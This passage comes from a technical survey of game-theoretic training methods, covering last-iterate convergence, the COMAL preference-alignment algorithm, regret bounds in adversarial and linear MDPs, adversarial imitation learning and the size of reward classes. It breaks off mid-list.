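Changing the game during training can also prevent the last policy from converging. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) constructs a game whose payoffs change periodically while its equilibrium stays the same. Optimistic Hedge fails to converge in this game, but an extragradient method succeeds. A trainer who rotates through batches of tasks may create similar changes, so theorems for a fixed game don't guarantee convergence in that setting.

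### Playing the average instead

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoid these difficulties with a reduction they call A2L. Each player runs an ordinary online algorithm internally but plays the running average of its outputs, so the last strategy played is the average of all those outputs.

The catch is that the internal algorithm needs to know how its options would have done against the opponent's internal strategy, which the opponent never plays. Linearity makes this recoverable. If $\bar u_t$ is the vector of returns against the opponent's running average, the vector against its latest internal strategy is

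$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-(t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the reward player's internal weights on speed are 0.5 in round 1 and 0.3 in round 2. It plays 0.5 in round 1 and the average of the two, 0.4, in round 2. Driving fast earns exactly the weight played, so the robot observes returns of 0.5 and 0.4. From these it computes $2\cdot0.4-0.5=0.3$, the return against the hidden round-2 weight.

When the method uses optimistic Hedge, the players' last strategies have a duality gap of order $(\log d)/T$ after $T$ rounds, where $d$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of options. This bound holds after every round, without fixing $T$ in advance. Tsuchiya proves that the method's dependence on $T$ and on the numbers of options cannot be improved unless each player knows how many options the other has.

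The result matters more for players who care about their payoff in every round than for a trainer who wants one policy at the end. As Cai and colleagues note, anyone who knows $T$ can run a no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and play the average in the last one. A2L also has to represent the running average in every round, which is easy when strategies are vectors but hard when they are neural networks. It requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, as does the theorem about averages.

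### What the trainer observes

So far the players have seen the exact return of every option. With bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. The average strategies can still approach equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Fiegel and colleagues prove that the last iterate must converge more slowly if the players learn independently and never see each other's actions. Its root-mean-square duality gap cannot fall faster than $T^{-1/4}$, and its expected duality gap cannot fall faster than $T^{-1/3}$.

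The reason is that a player learns less from its returns as its opponent nears equilibrium. When the reward player uses its equilibrium mixture, driving fast and driving carefully earn exactly the same, so the robot can't tell from its returns how to mix them. Fiegel and colleagues use two games that differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and require different strategies from one player. If that player's opponent is a distance $\delta_t$ from its equilibrium mixture in round $t$, the round provides information of order $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$, and the player needs a total of about 1 over all rounds to tell the games apart.

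If the opponent is allowed to play badly during training, $\delta_t$ can stay large, and $T$ rounds are enough to detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/2}$. If the opponent's last iterate must converge too, $\delta_t$ must shrink with $\varepsilon$, so the total is about $T\varepsilon^4$ and the smallest detectable $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues also give algorithms that reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. A version of A2L for bandit feedback reaches $T^{-1/5}$, with a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than for the root-mean-square gap.

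This lower bound does not apply to a trainer who knows the chosen reward. Such a trainer runs both players and can pass information between them. One recorded run of the robot gives an estimate of its return under every reward in the class, so the reward player gets noisy feedback on all its options. Fiegel and colleagues note that if the players could also observe each other's actions, and tried each action often enough, they could estimate the whole payoff matrix and solve it, which would restore the $T^{-1/2}$ rate. In a known environment, the trainer can compute all returns exactly.

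Bandit feedback better describes training in which human judges score each run by a standard nobody knows. An intermediate case is one where players see noisy returns for all their options but share nothing with each other. The best last-iterate rate that Cai and colleagues cite for this case is $T^{-1/7}$, which suggests that a trainer who can coordinate the players should do so.

### A language-model example

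COMAL, the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm of Liu and colleagues, applies moving-reference regularization to language models. Its game differs from the reward-selection game in that the opponent is another policy instead of a reward function. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model judges which answer is better. Each policy's payoff is its win rate minus one half. An equilibrium policy wins at least 50 percent of the time against any other policy.

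The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop approximates the equilibrium of a game in which a KL penalty ties both policies to a reference. With a fixed penalty and a small enough step size, the divergence to this equilibrium shrinks geometrically. The outer loop then makes the solution the new reference. Liu and colleagues prove that the divergence to the equilibrium of the original game never increases from one outer round to the next, and that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of that game. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium policy gives positive probability to every answer the initial policy can produce. It still holds when the inner solutions are approximate, as long as they are accurate enough.

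The first test used a game with three possible answers and circular preferences. Answer b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with 0.9, and a beats c with 0.8. The only equilibrium plays a and c with probability $4/11$ each and b with probability $3/11$. Three common methods circled away from it: iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), an iterative version of the related method IPO, and the self-play method SPPO. INPO, which keeps its reference policy fixed, settled on a different point, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

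For the larger experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on about 60,000 instructions, using the average judgment of two reward models as the preference model. The iterative methods ran for up to 18 rounds, and COMAL updated its reference every six rounds. The table gives COMAL's win rates in percent, as judged by the same preference model.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
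|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| IPO | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| INPO | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2 | 56.9 |

On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated rapidly from the seventh round. The table uses their best checkpoints and COMAL's final one, which favors COMAL's rivals. However, COMAL also strengthened its penalty after the sixth round on Llama, so the moving reference may not fully explain its lead there. On Qwen, all methods kept the same penalty, and COMAL's lead over the two strongest rivals was smaller but still clear. Training with COMAL changed Llama's general abilities little. Its score on a set of math problems went from 77.0 to 77.5, and on a coding test from 79.2 to 77.2.

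These win rates are against particular opponents, so they do not test the guarantee of 50 percent against every policy. COMAL also does not protect against the worse of its two reward models. The preference model averages their judgments, so a policy can win by scoring very well under one and poorly under the other. The policy would be robust to the reward only if the second player chose weights on the reward models instead of writing answers. The two loops would stay the same, as in the delivery example, where moving the reference raised the last policy's guarantee from 0.407 toward $3/7$.

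## Learning the policy: unknown environments and function approximation

When both players learn, the average policy's worst-case return falls short of the game value by at most the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds. Most of the algorithms described so far kept the policy player's regret small by assuming that the trainer knows the transition probabilities and can store an entry for every state. But a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn where its actions lead from its own runs, and a camera image has more possible values than any table could hold. Both difficulties increase the policy player's regret, and function approximation can add an error that further training does not remove.

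### Rewards that change between episodes

An adversarial Markov decision process describes the game from the policy player's side. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with fixed but unknown transition probabilities. In each episode, an adversary picks a reward function with values between 0 and 1, the learner picks a policy without seeing that function, and the policy runs once. If the reward player is the adversary and each round is one episode, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight is the policy player's regret in the theorem about average policies. Returns are now plain sums over $H$ steps, so they lie between 0 and $H$.

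Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the whole reward function after the episode, including rewards for state-action pairs it did not visit. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the rewards it collected, and under aggregate feedback, only their sum. In all three cases, it observes next states only along its own path; He (2026) states this for full information in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards*. When a trainer runs the reward-selection game, the reward player picks a function from a known class, and the trainer can evaluate that function at any state-action pair. The trainer therefore has full information about the rewards and needs to learn only the transitions.

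The regret bound must hold against an adaptive adversary, which can react to earlier episodes, because the reward player shifts weight to whichever reward the recent policies did poorly on. A bound that assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all $K$ reward functions before training, does not cover the game, however good its rate. With an adaptive adversary, regret still compares the learner with the best policy for the rewards that actually occurred. It ignores how the adversary would have reacted to a different policy, but the proof for average policies does not require that information.

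### The price of not knowing the transitions

Let $S$ be the number of states, counted over all steps of an episode, and $A$ the number of actions. The rates below omit logarithmic factors. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) recounts that the best achievable regret is of order $H\sqrt K$ if the learner knows the transitions and has full information. If the learner does not know the transitions, no algorithm can improve on order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, even with full information. Not knowing the transitions therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy by $SA$. With 100 states and 4 actions, bringing the average regret down to 1 percent of $H$ takes about 4 million episodes instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

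Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, match this lower bound with an algorithm that needs only bandit feedback. The best earlier bounds were $HS\sqrt{AK}$ and $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$. In each episode, the new algorithm picks the occupancy measure with the lowest estimated past loss plus a penalty that limits how fast its choice changes. Earlier algorithms of this kind had bounds that were too large by a factor of $\sqrt S$, partly because they allowed for the largest transition errors consistent with the data. Li and Tsuchiya instead estimate the loss that transition errors cause and add it to the losses the algorithm minimizes.

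The bound also holds under full information, because the learner can ignore the extra information. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour had already achieved regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in that setting, within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of the optimum. However, both results assume an oblivious adversary.

The optimal rate also applies only after very many episodes. Li and Tsuchiya's full bound has a second term that hardly grows with $K$ but is of order $H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\}$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is about $6\cdot10^{11}$ before constants and logarithms. Since the loss in any episode is at most 10, the bound is uninformative for about the first 60 billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

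### Optimism and mirror descent with linear features

A table treats every state as unrelated to every other. Linear Markov decision processes are the simplest standard model in which experience in one state helps in others. The model assumes a known feature map $\phi(s,a)$ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, and both transitions and losses must be linear in these features:

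$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi_h(s'),\qquad \ell^k_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^k_h.$$

Here $h$ is the step, $k$ is the episode, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 minus the reward. The vectors $\psi_h(s')$ are fixed but unknown to the learner, while the adversary can change $\theta^k_h$ in each episode. The feature vectors have length at most 1, the vectors $\theta^k_h$ have length at most $\sqrt d$, a similar bound holds for $\psi_h$, and the number of actions is finite. For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected value of $V$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is also linear in $\phi(s,a)$. The learner therefore has to estimate only $d$ numbers per step, however many states there are.

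*Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) gives an algorithm for this model that starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. In episode $k$, it does the following:

1. Run the current policy $\pi^k$ once, record the features and states along the way, and receive the loss vectors $\theta^k_h$.
2. For each step, compute the matrix $\Lambda_h=I+\sum_\tau\phi_h^\tau(\phi_h^\tau)^\top$ from the features of all past episodes $\tau$. The uncertainty about a pair is $u_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$.
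3. Going backward from the last step, fit the expected value of the next state by regularized least squares: $\hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_h^\tau\,\hat V_{h+1}(s^\tau_{h+1})$.
4. Estimate the loss that follows each action by $\hat Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top(\theta_h^k+\hat w_h)-\beta\,u_h(s,a)$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty.
5. Average over the policy's actions to get $\hat V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi^k_h(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_h(s,a)$, which step 3 needs for the step before.
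6. Update the policy by $\pi^{k+1}_h(a\mid s)\propto\pi^k_h(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\hat Q_h(s,a)}$.

Step 4 is optimistic, because it lowers an action's estimated loss more when the learner knows less about that action. If every pair has its own feature, as in a table, the uncertainty after $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. It is 1 for an untried action and 0.1 after 99 tries, so the policy favors untried actions until the learner has learned what they do. Step 6 is the mirror-descent step, the same state-by-state Hedge update as in Online Apprenticeship Learning. It minimizes the estimated loss plus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy.

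Least squares can give estimated transition probabilities that are negative or sum to more than one, and the resulting errors can multiply from step to step. Cassel and Rosenberg therefore shrink each feature vector in step 4, a detail the list omits, by a factor close to 1 where data are plentiful and close to 0 where they are scarce. In effect, reaching a poorly explored pair ends the episode with no further loss, which is again optimistic. The algorithm recomputes these factors and resets the policy to equal probabilities whenever the determinant of some $\Lambda_h$ has doubled, which happens only on the order of $dH\log K$ times.

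*Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to reach regret of order $\sqrt K$ with full information in this model, but its algorithm starts with an exploration phase that ignores rewards. Cassel and Rosenberg show why this is wasteful with an example in which the first action leads to one of two separate environments. One gives a loss of 1 in every step of the first half of the episode and the other gives no loss, so the second is better whatever happens later. The exploration phase still has to map both, whereas Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm soon stops visiting the first.

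The proof splits the regret into three parts. With high probability, the estimates are optimistic, so the part that compares them with the best policy in hindsight adds nothing. The second part is the usual regret of the Hedge updates in each state, weighted by how often the best policy visits that state. The third part is the loss the policies incur beyond what was estimated, which is roughly the sum of the uncertainties along the paths they took. Every visit reduces the uncertainty, so this sum grows slowly. In the tabular case, it behaves like $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$, which is about $2\sqrt n$.

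The total regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^4d^3K}+\sqrt{H^5dK\log A},$$

and the first term is within a factor of $\sqrt{Hd}$ of the lower bound. For $d=H=10$ it is about $3{,}200\sqrt K$, so the bound guarantees an average regret below 1 percent of $H$ only after about a billion episodes. This result does allow an adaptive adversary, so it applies to the game. The reward player has to estimate returns from the same episodes, and this adds noise to its losses but leaves its regret at order $\sqrt K$.

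### What linear rewards rule out

Designers should worry most about the assumption that rewards are linear in the known features. If two state-action pairs have the same features, they must earn the same reward under every function in the class. Features that predict where a delivery robot will go may not distinguish a scratched parcel from an intact one, because scratches don't affect the robot's movements. No reward in the class can then penalize scratches. Designers can add a feature for them, but the leading term of the bound grows as $d^{3/2}$, so doubling the number of features multiplies the required episodes by eight.

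Zhong and Zhang (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep linear transitions but allow arbitrary rewards, and their regret is of order $d^{3/4}H^2K^{3/4}$. The rate is slower because the policies become more complex with each update. After $l$ updates, the policy depends on $l$ past value estimates, and the statistical error grows with $l$. If the policy changed in every episode, the bound would become useless. Zhong and Zhang divide training into about $\sqrt K$ batches of $\sqrt K$ episodes and update the policy only between batches, using the average reward of the previous batch. If each update used the reward from a single episode, an adversary could set the reward to zero in exactly those episodes. Cassel and Rosenberg can update in every episode because, with linear rewards and their shrunken features, the sum of all past estimates still has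 a compact description. The algorithm by He gives rewards their own linear features, separate from those for transitions, and has the same $K^{3/4}$ rate while also protecting the privacy of the users whose data it learns from.

Progress has been faster under bandit feedback. In 2021 the best regret for linear models was of order $K^{14/15}$, and later work lowered the exponent to 8/9 and then 6/7. *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2023) reached $\sqrt K$ with an algorithm too slow to run, and $K^{3/4}$ with an efficient one. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) achieves $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ in polynomial time, and its learner needs to see only the total loss of each episode.

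The method represents each policy by its expected features at every step, and the expected loss is linear in these features. Because the transitions are unknown, so is the set of achievable feature vectors, and the algorithm starts with a larger convex set that contains it. For each candidate point, the algorithm either finds a mixture of policies whose average features are close to that point or removes a part of the larger set that includes the point.

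| Model | Feedback | Adversary | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Whole reward function | Oblivious | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Schlisselberg and colleagues |
| Table | Rewards collected | Oblivious | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | Li and Tsuchiya |
| Linear transitions and rewards | Whole reward function | Adaptive | $\sqrt{H^4d^3K}$ | Cassel and Rosenberg |
| Linear transitions, any rewards | Whole reward function | Adaptive | $d^{3/4}H^2K^{3/4}$ | Zhong and Zhang |
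| Linear transitions and rewards | Total loss only | Oblivious | $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ | Liu and colleagues |

Halving the average regret takes 4 times as many episodes when regret grows as $\sqrt K$, 16 times as many at $K^{3/4}$, and about 33,000 times as many at $K^{14/15}$. The other factors in the bounds also matter. For $d=H=10$, the bandit bound in the last row is about a million times the full-information bound for the same model, so it is better to give the learner the whole reward function when possible.

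### Why adversarial transitions are much harder

In all of these results the adversary changes only the rewards, so the best fixed policy for $K$ different reward functions is the best policy for their average, and it needs no memory. This can fail when the adversary changes the transitions. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that a fixed policy then no longer has one occupancy measure. The adversary can alter a single transition to make the same policy reach a state often in some episodes and rarely in others. The set of feasible occupancy measures also changes, so there is no fixed polytope to optimize over.

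Memory also becomes valuable. Suppose an elevator is out of order in half of the episodes, and the back door is locked in those same episodes. A robot that remembers the broken elevator can avoid the back door, but a policy that depends only on the robot's current position cannot use this information. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy must in general depend on the history of the episode. It also gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ and a matching lower bound. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about $10^{16}$, and the average regret falls below the maximum return of 10 only after about $10^{14}$ episodes.

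Regret is smaller if only a few steps are vulnerable, such as one unreliable router in a communication network. When the adversary controls $\Lambda$ consecutive steps and the learner knows which ones, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour obtain regret of order $H\sqrt{(SA)^{\Lambda+1}K}$. In the same example, limiting the adversary to one step reduces the $10^{14}$ episodes to about 1,600, and each additional adversarial step multiplies that number by 40.

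If the learner sees the whole transition function after each episode, it no longer needs exponentially many episodes, at least when it is compared with memoryless policies. But a 2013 result shows that achieving low regret is still computationally hard. Adding uncertain transitions to uncertain rewards therefore makes the problem much harder than the longer list of possibilities suggests.

### Beyond linear models

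Recent theory of adversarial imitation learning, where the reward player looks for rewards that separate the agent from an expert, allows much more general functions. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate action values with a function class $\mathcal F$ and use a convex class $\mathcal R$ for rewards. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about $\mathcal F$ and on two measures of complexity.

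The assumption is Bellman completeness. For any reward in $\mathcal R$ and any next-step value function that the algorithm might compute, $\mathcal F$ must contain the (regularized) reward plus the expected next value. Otherwise, no function in $\mathcal F$ equals the regression target. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, note that this restricts the environment and that a more expressive class does not guarantee it. Every function added to $\mathcal F$ can produce new value functions, whose targets $\mathcal F$ must then also contain.

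A covering number measures the size of a function class as the fewest functions needed for every member of the class to be within a given distance of at least one of them. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, much as the bound for Hedge depends on the logarithm of the number of options.

The generalized eluder dimension measures how often new data can be surprising. For a new state-action pair $z$ after pairs $z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}$, it uses

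$$D^2(z)=\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal F}\frac{(f(z)-g(z))^2}{\lambda+\sum_{j<k}(f(z_j)-g(z_j))^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. $D$ is large if two functions nearly agree on all past data but disagree about $z$. The dimension is the largest possible sum of $\min\{1,D^2\}$ over $K$ pairs. For linear functions, $D$ is essentially the uncertainty $u_h$ from the algorithm above, and the dimension is of order $d\log K$. A very flexible neural network can agree with another on all past data and still disagree on almost any new input. The dimension is then close to $K$, and the bound is empty.

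The algorithm also relies on optimization oracles, which are procedures that solve certain problems exactly. It uses them to find the best least-squares fit in $\mathcal F$, the largest disagreement $D$ for the exploration bonus, and the best reward in $\mathcal R$ for each update. The theorem is stated in terms of the number of episodes and demonstrations, and it assumes these problems can be solved. With neural networks, the only available method is gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find any of the three solutions.

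*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) replaces value estimates with a learned model of the transitions. It assumes that the true transition function belongs to a known class and again measures complexity with eluder dimensions and covering numbers.

Viano and colleagues study how little a learner must be able to represent to imitate an expert. They prove that a function class containing the true reward is not enough in general. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a class that contains the expert's value function, but it must query the expert for actions in states the learner reaches. OVI also plays a game, with an opponent that picks value functions instead of rewards. It learns the policy one step at a time, so the distribution of states at each step is fixed before the game for that step begins. The bound on the number of expert queries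 grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ for an error of $\epsilon$. In experiments, OVI outperformed methods that copy the expert's actions, by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

### What regularization buys

Zhou and colleagues add two penalties to the game. The policy is penalized by $\tau$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, and the reward player is penalized for large squared rewards on the state-action pairs that the expert and the agent visit. With $K$ episodes and $N$ demonstrations, the duality gap of this modified game is of order $1/K+1/N$. Without the penalties, comparable bounds under general function approximation are of order $1/\sqrt K+1/\sqrt N$ in the worst case. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 10 times as much data with the penalties, instead of 100 times.

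The penalties help because they give the objective curvature, so a small error near the minimum increases the loss only in proportion to the error's square. The policy's loss then depends on the squares of the exploration bonuses. These squares add up to a sum like $1+1/2+\dots+1/n$, which grows only logarithmically, whereas the bonuses themselves add up to about $2\sqrt n$.

But the fast rate applies to the regularized game, whose equilibrium is not the maximin policy, as the delivery example showed. Zhou and colleagues point out that their rates do not carry over directly to the original objective. The trainer can get closer to that objective by weakening the pull toward the reference policy, but a rough calculation shows that this loses the fast rate. The policy's part of the error is of order $1/(\tau K)$, while the shift of the equilibrium is at most proportional to $\tau$. Choosing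 $\tau$ of order $1/\sqrt K$ balances the two, and the total error is again of order $1/\sqrt K$. Regularization is therefore most useful to designers who want to stay near a trusted reference policy anyway.

### Network weights and the perturbed leader

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm returns a random draw from all its policies, as the theorem about averages requires. Averaging the weights of the networks would be more convenient, but it can destroy what the networks have learned. Take a small network that reads a position $x$ and computes a score

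$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

for turning right. With $w=(1,-1)$ and $v=(10,-10)$, the score is $10x$, so the robot turns right when $x$ is clearly positive and left when it is clearly negative. A second network with $w=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-10,10)$ has its two hidden units in the opposite order and computes exactly the same score. Both networks have the same policy and the same occupancy measure. But the average of their weights is zero everywhere, so the averaged network ignores its input and turns right half the time. Even without hidden units, averaging parameters would not average occupancy measures, as the robot at the two junctions showed, because the probability of a path is a product of action probabilities.

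*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha and Lee, 2023) optimizes the policy parameters directly and does not require the return to be concave in them. The method is designed for uncertain transitions, so the opponent picks an environment rather than a reward. The policy player uses follow the perturbed leader. In each round it draws a random vector $\sigma$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize the total return against all past environments plus $\langle\sigma,\theta\rangle$. The noise prevents the predictable jumps that make plain follow the leader fail. The opponent sees the policy and plays a best response.

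Both players need an oracle that solves their optimization problems approximately. Guha and Lee use projected gradient steps, which find a global optimum if the objective is gradient dominated. For a function $f$ to be minimized, this means that

$$f(x)-\min f\;\le\;\mathcal K\,\max_{\bar x}\,\langle x-\bar x,\nabla f(x)\rangle$$

for some constant $\mathcal K$. If no direction improves $f$ at $x$, then $x$ is already optimal. With $T_{\mathcal O}$ gradient steps per oracle call, the average worst-case shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

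$$\frac{2d^{3/2}DL}{\sqrt T}+c_\pi+c_W.$$

Here $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $D$ the diameter of the parameter set, and $L$ a bound on how fast the return changes with the parameters. The two players' oracle errors, $c_\pi$ and $c_W$, shrink as $1/\sqrt{T_{\mathcal O}}$ but do not depend on $T$.

The $T^{-1/2}$ rate is the same as for Hedge, but the factor $d^{3/2}$ makes the bound impractical for large networks. With a million parameters and $D=L=1$, the first term falls below 0.01 only after $4\cdot10^{22}$ rounds. The analysis also assumes exact returns rather than estimates from runs, and the guarantee applies to the series of policies as a whole, not to each policy.

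Gradient dominance is the more doubtful assumption. Guha and Lee state that it holds for the policy player when the policy is a full table of action probabilities. But this player's objective is a sum of returns from many environments, and a sum of gradient-dominated functions can be flat at points where the individual functions are not. If the property always held with a moderate constant, simple gradient steps would achieve low regret against adversarial transitions, which is hard to reconcile with the hardness result from 2013. When only rewards vary, the sum is the return under the summed rewards in a single environment. Apart from the noise term, gradient dominance is then a standard result for tabular policies, so this approach may suit the reward-selection game better than the problem for which Guha and Lee designed it.

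### Planning errors that never average out

Suppose that in every round the policy player plans against the current reward but ends up $\epsilon$ short of the best response. Its regret after $T$ rounds can be as large as $\epsilon T$, and dividing by $T$ leaves $\epsilon$. The theorem then guarantees only

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar\mu,r\rangle\;\ge\;v-\epsilon-\frac{\text{Reg}^r_T}{T}.$$

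More rounds shrink the last term but not $\epsilon$, which depends on how well each round's optimization works and on what the network can represent.

The robot at the two junctions, which turns left at each with probability $\theta$, can suffer this loss. If it starts at $\theta=0.5$ and the reward player runs Hedge from equal weights, the rewards for two left turns and for two right turns both give 0.25, so the weights stay equal. The robot's expected return, $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, has zero slope at $\theta=0.5$, so gradient steps leave the policy unchanged. The guarantee stays at 0.25 however long training runs, although choosing between two left turns and two right turns with a single coin flip at the start would guarantee 0.5. A little noise would move this robot's policy away from $\theta=0.5$, but a larger network can get stuck at a local optimum that small disturbances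 do not help it escape.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap between an expert and the learned policy into several parts. With a fixed step size, the parts due to a poor initial policy and a poor initial reward shrink as $1/K$, so in long runs they matter less than the parts that do not shrink. One of these is due to having only $N$ demonstrations and is of order $\sqrt{SAH^2/N}$. Another is proportional to the step size, so it stays the same unless the trainer uses a smaller step size for longer runs.

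The split also explains why a policy that starts as a copy of the expert, as is common, often deteriorates early in adversarial training. Xu and colleagues trace this to the reward, which still starts out random. They instead initialize the reward with the logarithm of the copied policy's action probabilities, which ranks policies much as the true reward does. This improved results in their experiments.

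A persistent planning error is also hard to detect. The trainer can normally check a policy by computing the duality gap, but this requires a best response to the average reward. If the same faulty planner computes that best response, the measured gap is too small. For the robot stuck at $\theta=0.5$, the planner finds no improvement, so the measured gap is zero, while the true gap is 0.25. The trainer can still run the policy to measure its return under each reward, so the guarantee of 0.25 is reliable. To discover that a guarantee of 0.5 was possible, the trainer needs a different planner, a fresh start or a richer network.

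## Large classes of reward functions

Most reward players so far have chosen from a short list of rewards or from weighted averages of a few features. Designers who worry that the class omits the true reward will want a larger one. But a larger class can require more data and computation, and it can make copying an expert the best the agent can do.

### Covering numbers

Hedge's regret over $k$ rewards grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k}$, so a longer list costs little. A finite list can also stand in for an infinite class. The shortest list that works has as many entries as the covering number $\mathcal N_\varepsilon(\mathcal R)$, which is the smallest $n$ for which some $r_1,\dots,r_n\in\mathcal R$ satisfy

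$$\min_{i\le n}\;\max_{s,a}\;|r(s,a)-r_i(s,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal R.$$

Replacing a reward with its neighbor on the list changes every return by at most $\varepsilon$. A reward player that runs Hedge on the list therefore has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{2T\ln\mathcal N_\varepsilon(\mathcal R)}+\varepsilon T$$

against the best reward in the whole class. The table shows how many rounds bring the first term below 0.01 per round, for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The figures for linear rewards use a standard upper bound on the covering number.

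| Reward class | Logarithm of the covering number | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rewards | 2.3 | 46,000 |
| 1,000 rewards | 6.9 | 138,000 |
| Linear in 10 features | 46 | 923,000 |
| Linear in 100 features | 462 | 9.2 million |
| Any reward on 400 state-action pairs | 1,565 | 31 million |

The logarithm grows in proportion to the number of features for linear rewards, and to the number of state-action pairs when each pair's reward can vary independently.

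Covering numbers apply to any class but don't make use of its structure. The linear rewards in the table have the form $\tfrac12(1+w^\top\phi)$, where the weight vector $w$ and the feature vector $\phi$ have length at most 1. Projected gradient steps on $w$ have regret at most $\tfrac12\sqrt T$ in any number of dimensions, so 2,500 rounds are enough. The regret bound does depend on the dimension if each of the $d$ weights can vary separately between −1 and 1, because the best weights may then be as far as $\sqrt d$ from the starting point.

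### Demonstrations and episodes

With an expert as the baseline, the trainer also has to estimate the expert's return under every reward in the class from one set of demonstrations. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where total returns lie between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations that suffices for an error of $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

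up to further logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ is the covering number of the reward class, $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The covering number affects how many demonstrations are needed because a set of demonstrations can, by chance, misrepresent the expert's return under some reward. With more rewards, there are more chances for such an error, so the error must be less likely for each reward. The number of demonstrations this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards. With $\delta=0.05$ and the same variance, a class with the covering number in the last row of the table needs about 158 times as many demonstrations as a list of 1,000 rewards. A class with a single reward needs none, because the task is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

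The size of the transition class affects only the number of training episodes, not the number of demonstrations. The bound for behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, depends instead on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The adversarial method therefore has the advantage when the reward class is much simpler than the policy class. It is unclear whether the factor $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ is necessary, since the paper's lower bound on the number of demonstrations is of order $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ and does not include it.

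More rewards also require more exploration when the transitions are unknown, but again only slightly more. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that knows $M$ reward functions and has to find a near-optimal policy for each. Learning the policies separately would take about $M$ times as many episodes as learning one. Their algorithm works in phases:

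1. In each episode, draw a reward from the current distribution over the $M$ rewards and follow an optimistic plan for it. All rewards share the same estimate of the transitions.
2. Run the same policies again, and use the fresh data to compute a cautious estimate of the return for every reward.
3. Multiply the weight of each reward by $e^{g/H}$, where $g$ is the gap between its optimistic and cautious estimates and $H$ is the length of an episode, and normalize.

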